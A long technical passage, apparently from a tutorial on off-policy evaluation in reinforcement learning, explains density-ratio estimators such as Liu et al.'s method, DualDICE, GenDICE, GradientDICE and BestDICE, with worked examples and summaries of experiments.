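This average involves no conditioning, so every record contributes to it. L(u,f) is zero for every f if and only if the mismatch averages zero for each next state, which means the balance equation holds in every state. For example, a test function that equals 1 in Fault and 0 in Normal recovers the equation for Fault alone. A smooth test function combines evidence from neighbouring states, so the method is usable even when no state repeats.

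With γ below 1, the loss also has to account for new starts:

L(u,f) = (1 − γ) · E[f(s₀)] + γ · E[ u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) · f(s′) ] − E[ u(s) · f(s) ]

The first expectation is over the start distribution and the other two are over the log. This version comes from Uehara, Huang and Jiang's *Minimax Weight and Q-Function Learning for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019). They point out that their version works for a log with any distribution of states, while Liu and colleagues' original formula for the discounted case requires the log to follow b's discounted occupancy.

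For the machine, setting u = 1 everywhere leaves the mix of states uncorrected and gives L(1,f) = 0.0697 · [f(Fault) − f(Normal)]. The factor 0.0697 is the shortfall in Fault, which is the inflow of 0.1014 minus the share of 0.0317.

### Searching for the worst violation

Nobody can try every function, so Liu and colleagues choose a class F of test functions and look for the ratio whose worst violation is smallest:

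min over u of max over f in F of L(u,f)²

The class must limit the size of f, because doubling f doubles L. Both u and f can be neural networks trained against each other, as in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This optimisation can be difficult.

A kernel removes the inner search. A kernel k(s,s̄) measures the similarity of two states. The Gaussian kernel, for instance, is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Sums of such bumps, with a limit on their overall size, form a large class of smooth test functions. Since L is linear in f, the maximum over this class has an exact formula, which in the average-reward case is

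max over f of L(u,f)² = E[ Δ · Δ̄ · k(s′,s̄′) ]

The expectation is over pairs of independent records, with bars marking the second record. A pair affects the loss only if its two records end in similar states, raising it when their mismatches have the same sign and lowering it when the signs differ. The loss thus averages over records with similar next states instead of over the many predecessors of one state.

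If the kernel is so narrow that no two next states count as similar, each record is compared only with itself, and the loss computed from a batch of records reduces to the sum of squared mismatches that the method was meant to avoid. If it is so wide that all states look alike, the only test function left is a constant, which at γ = 1 cannot detect any violation. Liu and colleagues set the kernel's width to the median distance between observed states. They represent u with a neural network, which they train to minimize the loss over all pairs of records in each batch. For discounted rewards, they treat each start as an extra record that leads into s₀.

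At γ = 1, multiplying u by a constant multiplies the unsquared loss by the same constant, so u = 0 gives a loss of zero. Liu and colleagues rule out this solution by dividing each candidate by its average over the log before computing the loss. With γ below 1, the start term fixes the scale of u, because the constant test function f = 1 gives L(u,1) = (1 − γ) · (1 − E[u]), which is zero only when E[u] = 1. At γ = 0.99, however, an error in E[u] changes L(u,1) by only a hundredth as much. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that normalising works better in the discounted case too.

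### The loss as an error in reward

A violation of the balance equation is not in itself a measure of how wrong the final estimate will be. Liu and colleagues connect the two by using the target policy's value function as the test function. The value function V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over the actions that π takes in s, and so the expected discounted reward from s onwards. Substituting it for f and collecting the terms that contain u gives

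L(u,V^π) = (1 − γ) · E[V^π(s₀)] − E[ u(s) · { V^π(s) − γ · π(a|s)/b(a|s) · V^π(s′) } ]

The first term is ρ(π), by the definition of value. In the second, the action ratio converts an average over b's actions into one over π's. For a given s, the expression in braces therefore averages to V^π(s) minus the discounted value of the next state under π. By the Bellman equation, this difference is the expected immediate reward of π in s. The second term is therefore E[ u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) · r ], which is the reward estimate that the candidate ratio would give with unlimited data. Writing ρ̂(u) for this estimate, the result is

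L(u,V^π) = ρ(π) − ρ̂(u)

The loss evaluated at the value function equals the error of the estimate, including its sign. This also holds at γ = 1 if u averages 1 over the log and V^π measures reward relative to the long-run average.

In the machine example, V^π is −1.17 in Normal and −19.14 in Fault. With the uncorrected ratio u = 1, the flow into Fault exceeds Fault's share by 0.0697, and the flow into Normal falls short of Normal's share by the same amount. Weighting these imbalances by V^π gives a loss of 0.0697 × (−19.14 + 1.17) = −1.253. This equals the true value, −0.117, minus the earlier estimate that corrected only the actions, 1.136. If each Fault step lost 5 instead of 10, the same imbalance would produce a smaller reward error, −0.708.

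### What the test class must contain

If F contains both V^π and −V^π, the error of the reward estimate is at most the maximum of L over F. The analyst does not know V^π but can choose F broad enough to plausibly include it. Uehara and colleagues show that it is enough for V^π to be a weighted average of functions in F, because L is linear and so its value at a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value among the functions being averaged.

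If the class F is too narrow, a bad ratio can have a loss of zero. In the machine example, if F contained only constants, the uncorrected ratio u = 1 would have zero loss, and the analyst would accept an estimate that is wrong by 1.253. The analyst cannot tell from the log whether F is broad enough, so relying on a small loss means assuming that it is.

A small loss also does not guarantee that the ratio is right. Uehara and colleagues show that in the extreme case where the true Q-function is the only test function, a constant weight can give the correct reward. In the machine example, with V^π as the only test function and no normalisation, a state ratio of −0.103 in both states has zero loss and gives exactly the correct reward, −0.117. But a ratio of two probabilities cannot be negative, and this one would give the wrong answer for almost any other reward function.

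To guarantee an accurate ratio as well as an accurate reward estimate, Liu and colleagues need a larger test class. For each state, it must include the value function for a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, which gives the expected discounted number of future visits to that state from the current one. If F contains all these functions and their negatives, the maximum loss is at least as large as the biggest error in the estimated occupancy of any state. An analyst who wants to reuse one ratio for several rewards, as in the repair-cost example, needs a test class that covers the value function for every reward of interest.

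These requirements are still milder than those of fitted Q-evaluation, which needs completeness to rule out divergence. This method only needs one class to contain the true ratio and the other to contain the value function, and a candidate class without the true ratio also works if some member has a small loss. For a close relative of this estimator, Uehara and colleagues bound the error by the smallest loss among the candidates plus a sampling-error term that grows with the richness of the classes. If the log is limited and the test function is very flexible, noise can look like a violation of the balance equation.

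### Tests on taxis, a pendulum and traffic lights

Liu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments, where they could run the target policy to find out its true reward.

| | Taxi | Pendulum | SUMO traffic simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Pick up and deliver passengers on a 5 × 5 grid | Swing a pendulum upright and keep it there | Switch traffic lights to reduce congestion |
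| State | One of 2,000 combinations of taxi position, waiting passengers and destination | Three continuous numbers | Number of vehicles in each lane |
| Target policy | Result of 1,000 training iterations | A near-optimal trained policy | Result of 10 training iterations |
| Behaviour policy | Mixture of the target policy and its version after 950 iterations | Mixture of the target policy and one whose training had not converged | Version after 6, 7, 8 or 9 iterations |
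| Typical log | 200 runs of 400 steps | 150 runs of 1,000 steps | 250 runs of 400 steps |

They compared it with the weighted forms of trajectory-wise and step-wise importance sampling, with the plain average of the logged rewards, and with the average reward over runs of the target policy, which shows what a live test could achieve. In Taxi they also estimated the transition probabilities and rewards from the log and used this model to calculate the target policy's reward. They scored each method by its mean squared error in predicting the target policy's reward over runs of the same length as those in the log.

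In Taxi, the ratio method estimated average reward almost as accurately as running the target policy, and more accurately than all the other methods. Its estimated occupancies of individual states were also close to the true ones, so its accuracy did not come from errors cancelling out. The method generally outperformed importance sampling in Pendulum and consistently outperformed it in the traffic simulator.

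Varying the run length is the most direct test of whether the method escapes the curse of horizon. In the discounted Taxi experiment, importance sampling became less accurate as runs got longer, while the ratio method became more accurate. Longer runs gave it more transitions and came closer to the infinite horizon for which the balance equation is exact. Raising γ also made importance sampling less accurate but had little effect on the ratio method.

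These experiments are good evidence that weighting visits works better than weighting trajectories on long runs, but weaker evidence that the method would work on a hospital's records. The behaviour policies were mostly earlier versions of the target policy or mixtures containing it, so the logs were likely to include much of what the target policy would do. The method also used the exact action probabilities of b. Outside Taxi, every competing method that corrected for the change of policy was a form of importance sampling, and none used a fitted Q-function.

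### Earlier methods that learn the ratio step by step

Liu and colleagues were not the first to use the backward condition. Hallak and Mannor (2017), in *Consistent On-Line Off-Policy Evaluation*, built it into an algorithm called COP-TD, which updates the ratio after every transition:

u(s′) ← u(s′) + α · [ u(s) · π(a|s)/b(a|s) − u(s′) ]

where α is a small step size. The bracket is the mismatch Δ from the average-reward case. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of learning values, adjusts the estimate for a state using the state that follows it. COP-TD adjusts the estimate for a state using the one that came before.

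Hallak and Mannor wanted the ratio mainly to learn a value function as if the data had come from the target policy. To show how much the mix of states can matter, they use a row of 100 states in which the old policy steps left with probability 0.51 and the new one steps right with probability 0.51. The action ratios are all within about 4% of 1, yet the new policy visits the rightmost state about 50 times as often as the old one. Their algorithm converges to the true ratio when it stores a separate number for each state. After each update, it has to adjust all these numbers so that none is negative and their average over the log is 1.

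That adjustment is hard to carry out with a neural network. Gelada and Bellemare (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning by Bootstrapping the Covariate Shift*, avoid it by mixing a little of the constant 1 into each update. The update then has a single solution, which fixes the scale. This solution is the ratio for a process that occasionally restarts from the old policy's long-run distribution, whereas the discounted occupancy restarts from p0. They used the ratios to choose which records a game-playing program should learn from, when all the data came from random play. Scores improved in three of five Atari games, stayed about the same in one and fell slightly in the other. In Pong, the network gave high ratios to frames in which the player returns the ball, which random play seldom does. These experiments tested learning to play, so they do not show how accurately the ratios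 would estimate a policy's reward.

### Two limits: the behaviour policy and its action ratios

The loss contains π(a|s)/b(a|s) for every logged transition, so the analyst has to know b. Hospitals don't record the probability of a doctor's decision, so with their data the analyst would have to fit a model of b. Errors in that model would affect both the estimated state ratio and the final weights. Later estimators avoid this problem by learning w(s,a) directly.

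The action ratios also add noise, even when the analyst knows them exactly, because a few records with large ratios can dominate the loss. In a log of 1,000 steps from the machine, about 19 are fast steps that end in a breakdown. Each gets a weight of five, and together they supply most of the evidence on how often the new policy would enter Fault.

Uehara and colleagues prove that, when the analyst can store a separate number for every state, the state-ratio method has a higher variance on large logs than the lowest achievable, which their own state-action version attains. Their formula gives an excess of about 7% for the machine. They repeated the Taxi experiment with single runs of 50,000 to 400,000 steps and a behaviour policy that mixed the target policy with a much earlier version of it. The state-action version had the lowest error, and the state-ratio method did better with action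 probabilities estimated from the log than with the true ones. Estimated probabilities match the actions in the log, which cancels some of the chance variation.

In this setting the state-action version gives the same answer as a model fitted to the log. The ranking is therefore the reverse of Liu and colleagues' Taxi result, in which the state-ratio method beat the fitted model. The two experiments used different behaviour policies and arranged their data differently. Uehara and colleagues' proof applies only as the log grows without limit, and they suggest that explicit action ratios may stabilise the estimate when data are scarce.

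## The DICE estimators: no knowledge of the logging policy needed

The state-ratio method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. Nachum and colleagues removed this requirement with DualDICE, which learns the full state-action ratio w(s,a) directly. It was the first of the DICE (distribution correction estimation) estimators.

The behaviour policy drops out when the balance equation describes state-action pairs instead of states:

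d^π(s′,a′) = (1 − γ) · p0(s′) · π(a′|s′) + γ · Σₛ,ₐ d^π(s,a) · P(s′|s,a) · π(a′|s′)

Replacing d^π(s,a) with d^D(s,a) · w(s,a) leaves the product d^D(s,a) · P(s′|s,a), which is the share of logged transitions that go from (s,a) to s′. The log therefore only has to show where each action led. The analyst doesn't need to know how likely the old policy was to choose that action, and the log can mix decisions from any number of unknown policies. The next action a′ doesn't have to come from the log either, because the analyst can sample it from the target policy at s′.

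### A quadratic with the ratio at its minimum

Nachum and colleagues start from a fact about parabolas. For positive numbers m and n, the function ½mx² − nx is lowest at x = n/m. If m is a pair's share of the log and n is its share of the target policy's occupancy, the lowest point is the density ratio. For fast steps of the machine, m = 0.0968 and n = 0.4297, so the minimum is at 4.4375. Adding up these parabolas over all pairs gives

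J(x) = ½ · E_D[x(s,a)²] − E_π[x(s,a)]

where E_D is an average over the log and E_π an average over the target policy's occupancy. The function x that minimises J is w. The analyst can estimate the first term from the log but not the second, since nobody has run the target policy.

The next step is a change of variables that treats x as if it were a reward. Define a new function ν by

ν(s,a) = x(s,a) + γ · E[ν(s′,a′)]

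with a′ drawn from π. This is the Bellman equation with x in place of r, so ν is the Q-function of π for the reward x. A policy's value is the average reward over its occupancy, and it is also (1 − γ) times the average Q-function at the start. Applied to the reward x, these two formulas give

E_π[x(s,a)] = (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

The right side needs only starting states and π's actions in them. Solving the definition of ν for x gives x = ν − γE[ν(s′,a′)], the amount by which ν fails to satisfy a Bellman equation with no reward. This difference is the Bellman residual of ν, and in terms of ν the objective is

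J(ν) = ½ · E_D[ (ν(s,a) − γ · E[ν(s′,a′)])² ] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

On its own, the first term would be lowest at ν = 0. The second term rewards large values of ν at the start, and the compromise between the two leaves residuals equal to the density ratio. For the machine, the solution is

| | ν | γ × average ν at the next step | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, careful | 25.18 | 24.68 | 0.493 |
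| Normal, fast | 29.68 | 25.24 | 4.4375 |
| Fault | 30.51 | 26.07 | 4.4375 |

Up to rounding, the residuals equal the ratios found earlier by dividing the true occupancies. The average of ν at the start is 27.43, and multiplying it by 1 − γ gives 2.74, the second moment of w that determined the effective sample size. This product equals the second moment because the value of π when the reward is w is E_D[w · w].

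### The bias from squaring single samples

The first term of J(ν) squares an average over next states, but a log with continuous states usually contains only one next state for each pair. Squaring the residual of each transition instead overestimates the term on average, because the average of squares exceeds the square of the average by the variance.

After a fast step, the machine is still in Normal 80% of the time, and the residual is 29.68 − 0.9 × 27.43 = 4.99. The other 20% of the time it is in Fault, and the residual is 29.68 − 0.9 × 30.51 = 2.22. The average residual is 4.4375, and its square is 19.7, but the average of the squared residuals is 20.9. The difference depends on ν, so minimising the sum of squares also favours functions ν that vary little between possible next states.

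In this example the shortcut changes the decision, because it makes a policy that loses money look profitable. Even with unlimited data, and with ν averaged exactly over π's actions in the next state, the minimising ν has average residuals of 0.513, 4.62 and 3.33. Faults get about three quarters of the weight they should have, and the estimated value of the new policy is 0.288 instead of −0.117.

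Two next states sampled independently from the same state-action pair would remove the bias, because the expected product of their residuals is the square of the expected residual. But a log of real events almost never contains the second sample, which researchers call the double-sampling problem.

### Fenchel duality

Nachum and colleagues avoid the square with Fenchel duality, which describes a convex curve as the upper edge of all its tangent lines. For half a square, the description is

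½x² = max over ζ of (ζx − ½ζ²)

For a fixed ζ, the expression in brackets is a straight line in x with slope ζ. It touches the curve at x = ζ and lies ½(x − ζ)² below it everywhere else. At x = 3, for example, the lines with slopes 2 and 4 both have height 4, while the line with slope 3 touches the curve at height 4.5.

Straight lines are useful because a line's average height over noisy residuals equals its height at the average residual. With ζ = 4.4375, the tangent line has height 12.31 at the residual 4.99 and height 0 at the residual 2.22. Weighted by 80% and 20%, these heights average to 9.85, which is exactly half the square of the average residual. Each transition can therefore contribute its own noisy residual without causing bias.

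This works only if ζ is chosen for the pair (s,a) before the next state is known. If ζ could take a different value for each of the two outcomes of a fast step, the maximum would use the slopes 4.99 and 2.22, and the result would again be the biased average of squares. A neural network flexible enough to memorise each record can cause the same bias when every pair occurs only once.

Replacing the square with its tangent lines, and allowing a different slope ζ(s,a) for each pair, gives the DualDICE objective:

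min over ν, max over ζ of E_D[ ζ(s,a) · (ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′)) − ½ζ(s,a)² ] − (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

This is a saddle-point problem. For any ν, the best ζ is the average residual of ν, so at the solution ζ equals the ratio w, and no further calculation is needed.

The function ν also acts as a test function, like those in the previous method. For a fixed ζ, the terms that contain ν measure how far ζ violates the balance equation for pairs, with the sign reversed. If ζ violated the equation anywhere, some ν could lower the objective without limit. The maximising ζ must therefore satisfy the balance equation, and for γ below 1 the true ratio is the only function that does. The term −½ζ² makes the optimisation better behaved but does not change the solution.

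In practice ν and ζ are two neural networks, and the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of logged transitions and a batch of starting states.
2. For each next state and each starting state, draw an action from the target policy.
3. Average the objective over the two batches.
4. Change the parameters of ν slightly to lower the objective, and those of ζ slightly to raise it.
5. After many rounds, estimate the value as the average of ζ(s,a) · r over the log.

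Rewards first appear in step 5, and the behaviour policy does not appear at all.

Assuming that w is bounded, Nachum and colleagues bound the mean squared error of the estimate by the sum of three terms. The first depends on how well the two function classes can represent the solution, the second on how far the training is from the optimum, and the third shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of transitions. Larger networks reduce the first term but make the second harder to control. With linear functions, they can prove that training converges under mild conditions, but linear functions may represent the ratio badly.

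### DualDICE on Taxi, Cartpole and Reacher

Nachum and colleagues first compared DualDICE with the older temporal-difference approach on Taxi, at γ = 0.995. Taxi is small enough that they could solve both methods exactly with matrix operations, which ruled out poor training, and the two were similarly accurate. To match the older method, they had DualDICE estimate one ratio per state, which requires the action ratios and therefore the behaviour policy. The Taxi result therefore checks the mathematics but doesn't test the claim that DualDICE can work without knowing that policy.

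The other two tasks have continuous states and required neural networks. In Cartpole, a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and each step earns 1, or −1 if the pole has fallen. The target policy put weight 0.7 on a trained controller and the rest on random actions. In the hardest case, the behaviour policy put weight 0.55 on the trained controller, which lowered the average reward from about 0.8 to about 0.1, so averaging the logged rewards would have badly underestimated the target policy's reward. The log held 200 runs of 250 steps.

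In Reacher, a robot arm uses continuous actions to move its tip to a goal. Both policies added random noise to the same trained controller, with standard deviations of 0.1 for the target policy and up to 0.4 for the behaviour policy. The corresponding average rewards were about −0.12 and −0.50. The log held 1,000 runs of 40 steps.

DualDICE came close to the true value in all these cases, and closer when the two policies were more alike. Gelada and Bellemare's version of the temporal-difference method approached the true value on Cartpole only when the policies were similar. On Reacher, its training was too unstable to learn anything. It did even worse when it had to estimate the behaviour policy from the log, as it would have to with hospital records.

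The experiments also included a learned simulator, a doubly robust estimator and a Q-function. These performed reasonably on tasks with a few discrete actions but worse on tasks with continuous actions. On Reacher, the Q-function gave an estimate below −0.4 in the hardest case. It was trained by minimising the Bellman error directly, so this result is weak evidence about how well fitted Q-evaluation would perform.

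The derivation also works for convex functions other than the half-square, including |x|^p/p, although the ratio is then a power of the residual instead of the residual itself. Nachum and colleagues compared p = 1.25, 1.5, 2 (the half-square), 3 and 4 on a 10 × 10 grid where the reward rises towards one corner. The exponent 1.5 consistently gave the smallest errors, often by a wide margin, and they used it for Cartpole and Reacher. All five exponents would give the same ratio with unlimited data and perfect training. The differences come from how training behaves, and they leave a fuller explanation to future work.

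### GenDICE and the average reward

DualDICE needs γ below 1, because ν sums x over an infinite future. Estimation is already difficult when γ is just below 1. For the machine at γ = 0.99, with the log again following the old policy's occupancy, the average of ν at the start rises from 27 to about 273, but the ratios still lie between 0.48 and 4.34, so the estimator has to recover a small difference between large numbers. This may explain why *GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) found that DualDICE became unstable as γ was raised from 0.95 towards 1.

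Their own method also covers the long-run average reward. It leaves out the change of variables and compares the two sides of the balance equation for pairs directly. For a candidate ratio, one side is the weighted log, d^D(s,a) · w(s,a), and the other is the flow into each pair. GenDICE minimises a chi-squared divergence between them, plus a penalty:

divergence(inflow, weighted log) + (λ/2) · (E_D[w] − 1)²

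The penalty pushes the average ratio over the log towards 1. At γ = 1 this rules out the all-zero solution, which Liu and colleagues avoided by normalising. Zhang, Dai and colleagues prove that any positive penalty weight λ is enough, because the true ratio brings both terms to zero. Penalties usually enforce a condition exactly only as λ grows without limit, and a very large λ makes training noisy.

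Both terms contain squares of averages, so GenDICE applies Fenchel duality to each, which gives another saddle-point problem. The ratio must also be non-negative, so GenDICE squares the output of its network.

On Reacher and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, GenDICE had lower errors than DualDICE for discounted rewards. It also outperformed importance sampling and a learned model for both discounted and average rewards. Without the penalty, training drifted to a useless solution. On harder problems, where the policies differed more, GenDICE gave reasonable results only with the larger learning rates tested.

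In Taxi it was more accurate than a model fitted to the log. This is a little surprising, because Uehara and colleagues had shown that a state-action ratio stored as a table gives the same answer as the fitted model. The gap may come from state-action pairs missing from the log, or from stopping before the equations were solved exactly.

### GradientDICE's objection

A saddle-point problem is convex-concave if its objective curves upwards or is flat in the function being minimised, and curves downwards or is flat in the one being maximised. Proofs that gradient training converges usually depend on this property. In *GradientDICE*, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020) point out what they call a fundamental contradiction in GenDICE. Its problem is convex-concave when posed in terms of the ratio itself, but may not be once the ratio is the square of a network's output. Without the square, the ratio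 may become negative, and the proof that GenDICE finds the right answer no longer holds.

Their example has one state and two actions. Both policies choose the two actions equally often, so the true ratio is 1 for each action. The estimated ratios are the squares of the outputs, so if both outputs are zero, the estimated ratios are also zero, and changing the outputs slightly has no first-order effect on them. With suitable values for the other variables, every derivative is zero and training stops there. Training that started slightly away from this point would move further from it, so the example shows a gap in the guarantee more than a likely failure.

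GradientDICE replaces the divergence with a squared imbalance:

½ · E_D[ ((inflow − weighted log) / d^D)² ] + (λ/2) · (E_D[w] − 1)²

This version does not need to constrain the ratio to be non-negative. If the target policy can eventually reach every state-action pair from every other, the Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about non-negative matrices, implies that all solutions of the balance equation at γ = 1 are multiples of one another. Requiring an average of 1 leaves only the true ratio, which is non-negative. Fenchel duality again removes the squares.

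Zhang, Liu and Whiteson prove that training converges when both functions are linear in fixed features, but their proof does not cover neural networks. At γ = 1 the proof requires an extra penalty on the size of the parameters, which biases the estimate. The bias vanishes as the penalty shrinks if the features can represent the true ratio and some further conditions hold.

DualDICE, GenDICE and GradientDICE were compared on a chain of 13 states at six discount factors γ from 0.1 to 1. GradientDICE ended with a lower error than GenDICE in four of the six cases when each state-action pair had its own stored value, and in five of the six with linear features. Its learning curves were steadier in every case. DualDICE was the most accurate at γ = 0.1 but became unstable as γ rose.

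With neural networks on Reacher, GradientDICE and GenDICE ended with similar errors, though GradientDICE again had smoother curves. DualDICE was the steadiest, but it learned more slowly and failed at γ = 1. GradientDICE's provable convergence therefore seems to have made training smoother more than it improved the final estimates.

### One linear program

The three derivations look unrelated, but Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian*, show that all three come from one linear program. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear quantity under linear conditions, and every such program has a partner with the same optimal value. For off-policy evaluation the two partners are:

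| | Occupancy side | Q-function side |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | d(s,a) | Q(s,a) |
| Optimise | Maximise Σₛ,ₐ d(s,a) · R(s,a) | Minimise (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀,a₀)] |
| Condition | d satisfies the balance equation | Q satisfies the Bellman equation |
| Solution | d^π | Q^π |
| Optimal value | ρ(π) | ρ(π) |

Each set of conditions has only one solution, so neither side involves a real choice. The benefit of the program is that it joins the two sides in a single expression, the Lagrangian, which replaces the conditions with a second unknown function. With d(s,a) written as d^D(s,a) · ζ(s,a), it is

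L(ζ,Q) = (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀,a₀)] + E_D[ ζ(s,a) · (r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)) ]

to be maximised over ζ and minimised over Q. At the solution, ζ is the density ratio and Q is the Q-function. The ratio acts as a test function for the Bellman equation, and the Q-function as a test function for the balance equation.

Training on L directly tends to be unstable because L has no curvature in either function. The simplest example is xy, minimised over x and maximised over y. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both variables take small simultaneous gradient steps, they circle around it and slowly drift outwards. Subtracting ½y² makes them spiral inwards instead, provided the steps are small enough.

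Yang and colleagues therefore consider several additions to L. A regulariser penalises large values of either ζ or Q and supplies the missing curvature. The analyst can also leave the reward r out during training, since the ratio does not depend on it. Finally, there are two redundant constraints, that ζ is non-negative and that it averages 1. The true ratio satisfies both already, but they can keep training away from impossible candidates. The earlier estimators are particular combinations:

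| | Function penalised | Reward used in training | ζ ≥ 0 enforced | Average of 1 enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uehara and colleagues' state-action version | Neither | No | No | No |
| DualDICE | Ratio | No | No | No |
| GenDICE | Q | No | Yes | Yes |
| GradientDICE | Q | No | No | Yes |
| BestDICE | Ratio | Optional | Yes | Yes |

DualDICE's ν is Q with its sign reversed. Based on their tests, Yang and colleagues recommend the BestDICE combination, preferably with the reward included. Chen and colleagues trace other methods to the same construction, including OptiDICE for finding good policies and CoinDICE for confidence intervals.

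### Three read-outs and their biases

After training, the estimates of both functions can be used to calculate the policy's value in three ways. The ratio read-out is the weighted average reward, E_D[ζ(s,a) · r]. The Q read-out is (1 − γ) · E[Q(s₀,a₀)], plus a correction if the constraint on the average was used. The Lagrangian read-out substitutes both functions into L and is doubly robust, meaning that it gives the correct value if either function is correct.

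A regulariser can move the solution away from the true functions. Yang and colleagues examine eight configurations, which differ in which function they penalise, whether they use the reward and whether they restrict the ratios to be non-negative. They ask which estimates computed from the solution would be correct with unlimited data and function classes that can represent any function.

| Function penalised | Reward used | ζ ≥ 0 enforced | Number of configurations | Ratio read-out | Q read-out |
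|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | Yes or no | Yes or no | 4 | Right | Biased |
| Q | No | Yes or no | 2 | Right | Biased |
| Q | Yes | No | 1 | Biased | Right |
| Q | Yes | Yes | 1 | Biased | Biased |

When the penalty is on the ratio, L is still linear in Q. If ζ violated the balance equation, changing Q could lower the objective without limit, so ζ has to equal w whatever the penalty. The penalty therefore distorts only Q. In the machine example, with the half-square penalty and the reward included, the solution for Q is Q^π − ν. The ratio read-out is still −0.117, but the Q read-out is −0.117 − 2.74 = −2.86.

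If the penalty is on Q and the reward is left out, the solution is Q = 0 everywhere, assuming the penalty is lowest at zero. The penalty then doesn't shift the ratio, which is again correct. The value estimate computed from Q is useless because Q was trained without the rewards.

Including the reward and putting the penalty on Q reverses the roles. L is linear in ζ, so if Q violated the Bellman equation, maximizing over ζ would raise the objective without limit. Q must therefore equal Q^π, and the penalty distorts the ratio instead. This argument requires that ζ can take either sign. If ζ cannot be negative, the Bellman equation is enforced in only one direction, and both read-outs are biased.

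The ratio read-out is thus correct in six configurations for stabilising the training, and the Q read-out in one. These counts do not show that ratio estimates are more accurate on a finite log, a question Yang and colleagues tested separately.

### Tests of the combinations

Yang and colleagues tested three read-outs on a grid, Cartpole and Reacher, with 400 recorded runs per task and with behaviour policies at different distances from the target policy. For each read-out they chose a regulariser that should not bias it. The ratio read-out gave the best estimates throughout, and the Q read-out was much worse. The Lagrangian read-out was sometimes as good as the ratio read-out but varied more between runs. Its double robustness gave little protection, presumably because both trained functions were wrong.

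On the grid, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, they also multiplied the rewards by 10 or 100, or added 5 or 10 to each, then converted the estimates back to the original scale. With linear functions, all three read-outs converged to about the same value on the original rewards, but the Q read-out failed to converge in the same number of training steps on the changed rewards. With neural networks, the ratio read-out stayed roughly the same under all the changes, while the other two were sensitive to them.

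The scale of the Q-function probably explains much of this. At the discount of 0.99 used in these tests, adding 10 to every reward raises every Q-value by 1,000 but leaves the true ratio unchanged. Standardising the rewards before training could reduce the problem. Yang and colleagues tried target networks, slowly updated copies that make Q-functions easier to train, but the sensitivity remained. However, their Q-functions came from the saddle-point problem, so the comparison does not show how ratios would perform against fitted Q-evaluation.

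Removing either redundant constraint made training less stable and the estimates less accurate, even with γ below 1. GradientDICE objects to squaring the network's output to keep the ratios non-negative, because this removes the guarantee of convergence, but it helped in these experiments. Including the reward made little difference.

Yang and colleagues also tried squaring single-sample residuals, which avoids the saddle point. This reduced the variance on the grid and gave better estimates on Cartpole, but it was biased on Reacher, which has continuous actions. They advise against it unless the actions are discrete and the system is known to be nearly deterministic. The machine is not nearly deterministic, and this method got the sign of the new policy's value wrong there.

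### What remains difficult about min-max training

None of the convergence proofs covers two neural networks trained against each other, which is the case that matters for most applications. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) describes this optimisation as the major bottleneck of the DICE estimators. It proposes SpectralDICE, which factorises the transition probabilities to find features in which both the Q-function and the ratio are linear. This avoids the difficult optimisation, but the features have to be learned from the logged data.

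It is also hard to tell when training has succeeded, unlike in ordinary regression, where a falling error on held-out data is a sign of progress. In a saddle-point problem, one function is trained to lower the objective and the other to raise it, so a low value can mean either a good ratio or a poor test function.

Researchers can get around this in simulations by running the target policy to measure its true value. In their Reacher comparison, Zhang, Liu and Whiteson chose the learning rate and penalty weight for each estimator by minimising its error against the true value. A hospital could not do this, because it does not know the true value. An analyst who has only a log may therefore get less accurate estimates from the same methods than the published results suggest.

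Choosing an estimator is a similar problem. Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, ran DualDICE, GenDICE and BestDICE in six simulated environments. GenDICE had the lowest error of the three in five environments, but in the sixth its squared error was more than 400 times that of BestDICE.

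## Estimating the ratio by repeated fitting or by averaging

Fitted Q-evaluation needs only a series of ordinary regressions, and several researchers have looked for an equally simple way to estimate the density ratio. One reason is that the DICE estimators are unstable to train. *AVG-DICE* (Che, Chan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this instability partly to learning several functions at once.

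The other motive is that the guarantees for saddle-point methods depend on a rich test class. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) cite a standard condition that requires the test class to contain, up to a constant factor, the imbalance of every candidate ratio. They call this condition quite restrictive.

### Realizability and completeness

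Realizability and completeness apply to classes of ratios as well as to classes of Q-functions. A realizable class contains the true ratio, and a complete one also contains every update of its members.

One class of ratios for the machine contains those that take one value for careful steps and a second, shared value for fast steps and Faults, and that average 1 over the log. The true ratio is 0.493 for careful steps and 4.4375 for the other two, so it belongs to this class, which makes the class realizable. The balance equation can be used as an update rule that sets each pair's new ratio to the flow into that pair divided by the pair's share of the log. Applied once to a ratio of 1 everywhere, this rule gives 0.556 for careful steps, 5 for fast steps and 1 for Faults. Fast steps and Faults no longer share a value, so the updated ratio is outside the class, which means the class is not complete.

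Jiang and Xie describe processes in which completeness holds by design for Q-functions. In these processes, each transition probability is the inner product of known features of the current state and action with some function of the next state, and the expected reward is linear in the same features. Every update is then linear in those features too, but few analysts working with real records know features that meet these conditions.

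Without completeness, even good data may not be enough. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove that learning a policy from logged data with a manageable number of samples requires either restrictive coverage conditions or stronger assumptions about the function class than supervised learning needs. Ordinary coverage and a class that contains the true Q-function are not sufficient. They also show that with linear functions, the gap between learning from a log and learning by experiment can be arbitrarily large, even when the number of features is fixed.

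Foster and colleagues call the obstacle "over-coverage", presumably because data from states a policy seldom visits can do harm, as in the two-state example where fitted Q-evaluation diverged. Their result rules out a general guarantee based on the Q-function, but an analyst may still succeed on a particular problem, or can instead assume something about the density ratio.

### One round of fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

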